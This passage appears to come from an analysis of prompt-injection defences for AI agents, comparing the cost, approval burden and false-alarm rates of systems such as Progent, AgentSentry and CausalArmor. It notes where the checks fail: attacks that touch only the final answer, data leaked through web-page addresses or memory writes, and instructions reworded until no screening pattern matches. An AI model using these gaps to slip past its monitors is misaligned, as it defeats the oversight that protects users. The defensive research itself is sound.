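CaMeL requires a rewritten agent, and FIDES requires its own planner. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent can run between the agent and its tools without changes to the agent's code. AgentSentry also works with an unmodified model, but the runtime has to save its state, replay a step and swap parts of the context. A company that rents a finished agent may not have that much control over the runtime.

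People also have to spend time writing the rules, which took 75 minutes for 15 tools in the seven-day PACT trial, or five minutes per tool. At that rate, 100 tools would take a little over eight hours, which is not much for a company that runs thousands of tasks a day. But this estimate covers only the first version, and someone has to review the rules whenever a tool gains a new argument or use. Progent saves people time by having a language model write the permissions, but this adds model calls.

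Ten of the 41 defences also need people to write policies or grant permissions. Wang and colleagues ask how willing users are to do this work and whether they can write good policies.

Approval requests can easily become the largest burden of running a defence. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tries to limit them by rating each tool's severity. Writing a file counts as 3, sending an email as 5, and running a shell command as 8. In a clean session, a person has to approve only calls rated 8 or more. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the threshold falls to 3.

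The paper's tests assume that 40% of harmless sessions take in untrusted content and that people wrongly reject 2% of harmless calls. If each of the company's 10,000 tasks sends one email, 4,000 emails would need approval, and people would wrongly stop 80 of them. If each decision took 15 seconds, a figure invented for this example, the approvals would take nearly 17 hours a day. Many office agents read outside text in far more than 40% of their sessions, so their approvals would take longer.

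### Checking less often

CausalArmor avoids the overhead of a full check at every step. It runs only before consequential actions and uses a small model to score all the altered versions of the context in one batch. A language model cleans the outside text only if the scores indicate an attack.

In DoomArena, benign runs took 1.38 times as long with CausalArmor as without a defence, and 1.16 times as long with PIGuard. The company also has to pay to host the small model, and that cost doesn't appear in the agent's token bill.

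Cleaning only the flagged text saves little if there are many false alarms. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead can approach that of constant cleaning if the system flags many steps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, CausalArmor intervened in 45% to 66% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model, so a deployment with similar results would run the cleaning step quite often.

AgentSentry could also wait for a consequential action. Suppose each of the 10,000 tasks contains one consequential action, and AgentSentry runs only before that action instead of after all 3.5 or so tool returns. If every check costs the same and has the same independent chance of a false alarm, the daily sum changes like this:

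| Daily effect | After every tool return | Before the consequential action |
|---|---|---|
| Extra run time | 58 hours | 17 hours |
| Extra tokens | 70 million | 20 million |
| Interventions | 412 | 120 |
| False alarms per attack | 41 | 12 |

If half the tasks only look something up and contain no consequential action, the figures in the last column halve again. Nobody has measured this version of AgentSentry, and the estimate is probably too low. In the delayed invoice run, the latest tool output before the payment is a bank balance, so a single late check would have to examine all the outside text the agent has read. That check would take more computation than an average one, and the extra text could trigger more false alarms.

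It would also miss some attacks. In the travel case, the attack affected only the final answer, so the check would never have run.

Attacks that make the agent collect too much information are a more serious problem. AgentSentry stops most of them only because of its trend test, and a version that checked only the final email would have no earlier scores to calculate a trend from.

When a defence checks only consequential actions, its protection and its savings also depend on which actions are on the list. Opening a web page can leak private data, because the page's address can carry that data to the site's owner, and every adaptive attack that beat AttriGuard made the agent open a page. Saving a note to memory can do harm in a later session. Adding both actions to the list closes these gaps, but an agent that browses the web all day would then need a check at almost every step, which removes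 most of the savings.

*LivePI* (2026) notes that a check at the tool call comes after the model has read the injected text and reasoned about it. Its defence therefore screens the input with fixed patterns before the model reads it, then checks each tool call against a policy. The pattern screening adds very little computation because it needs no extra model call, but an attacker can reword an instruction until no pattern matches.
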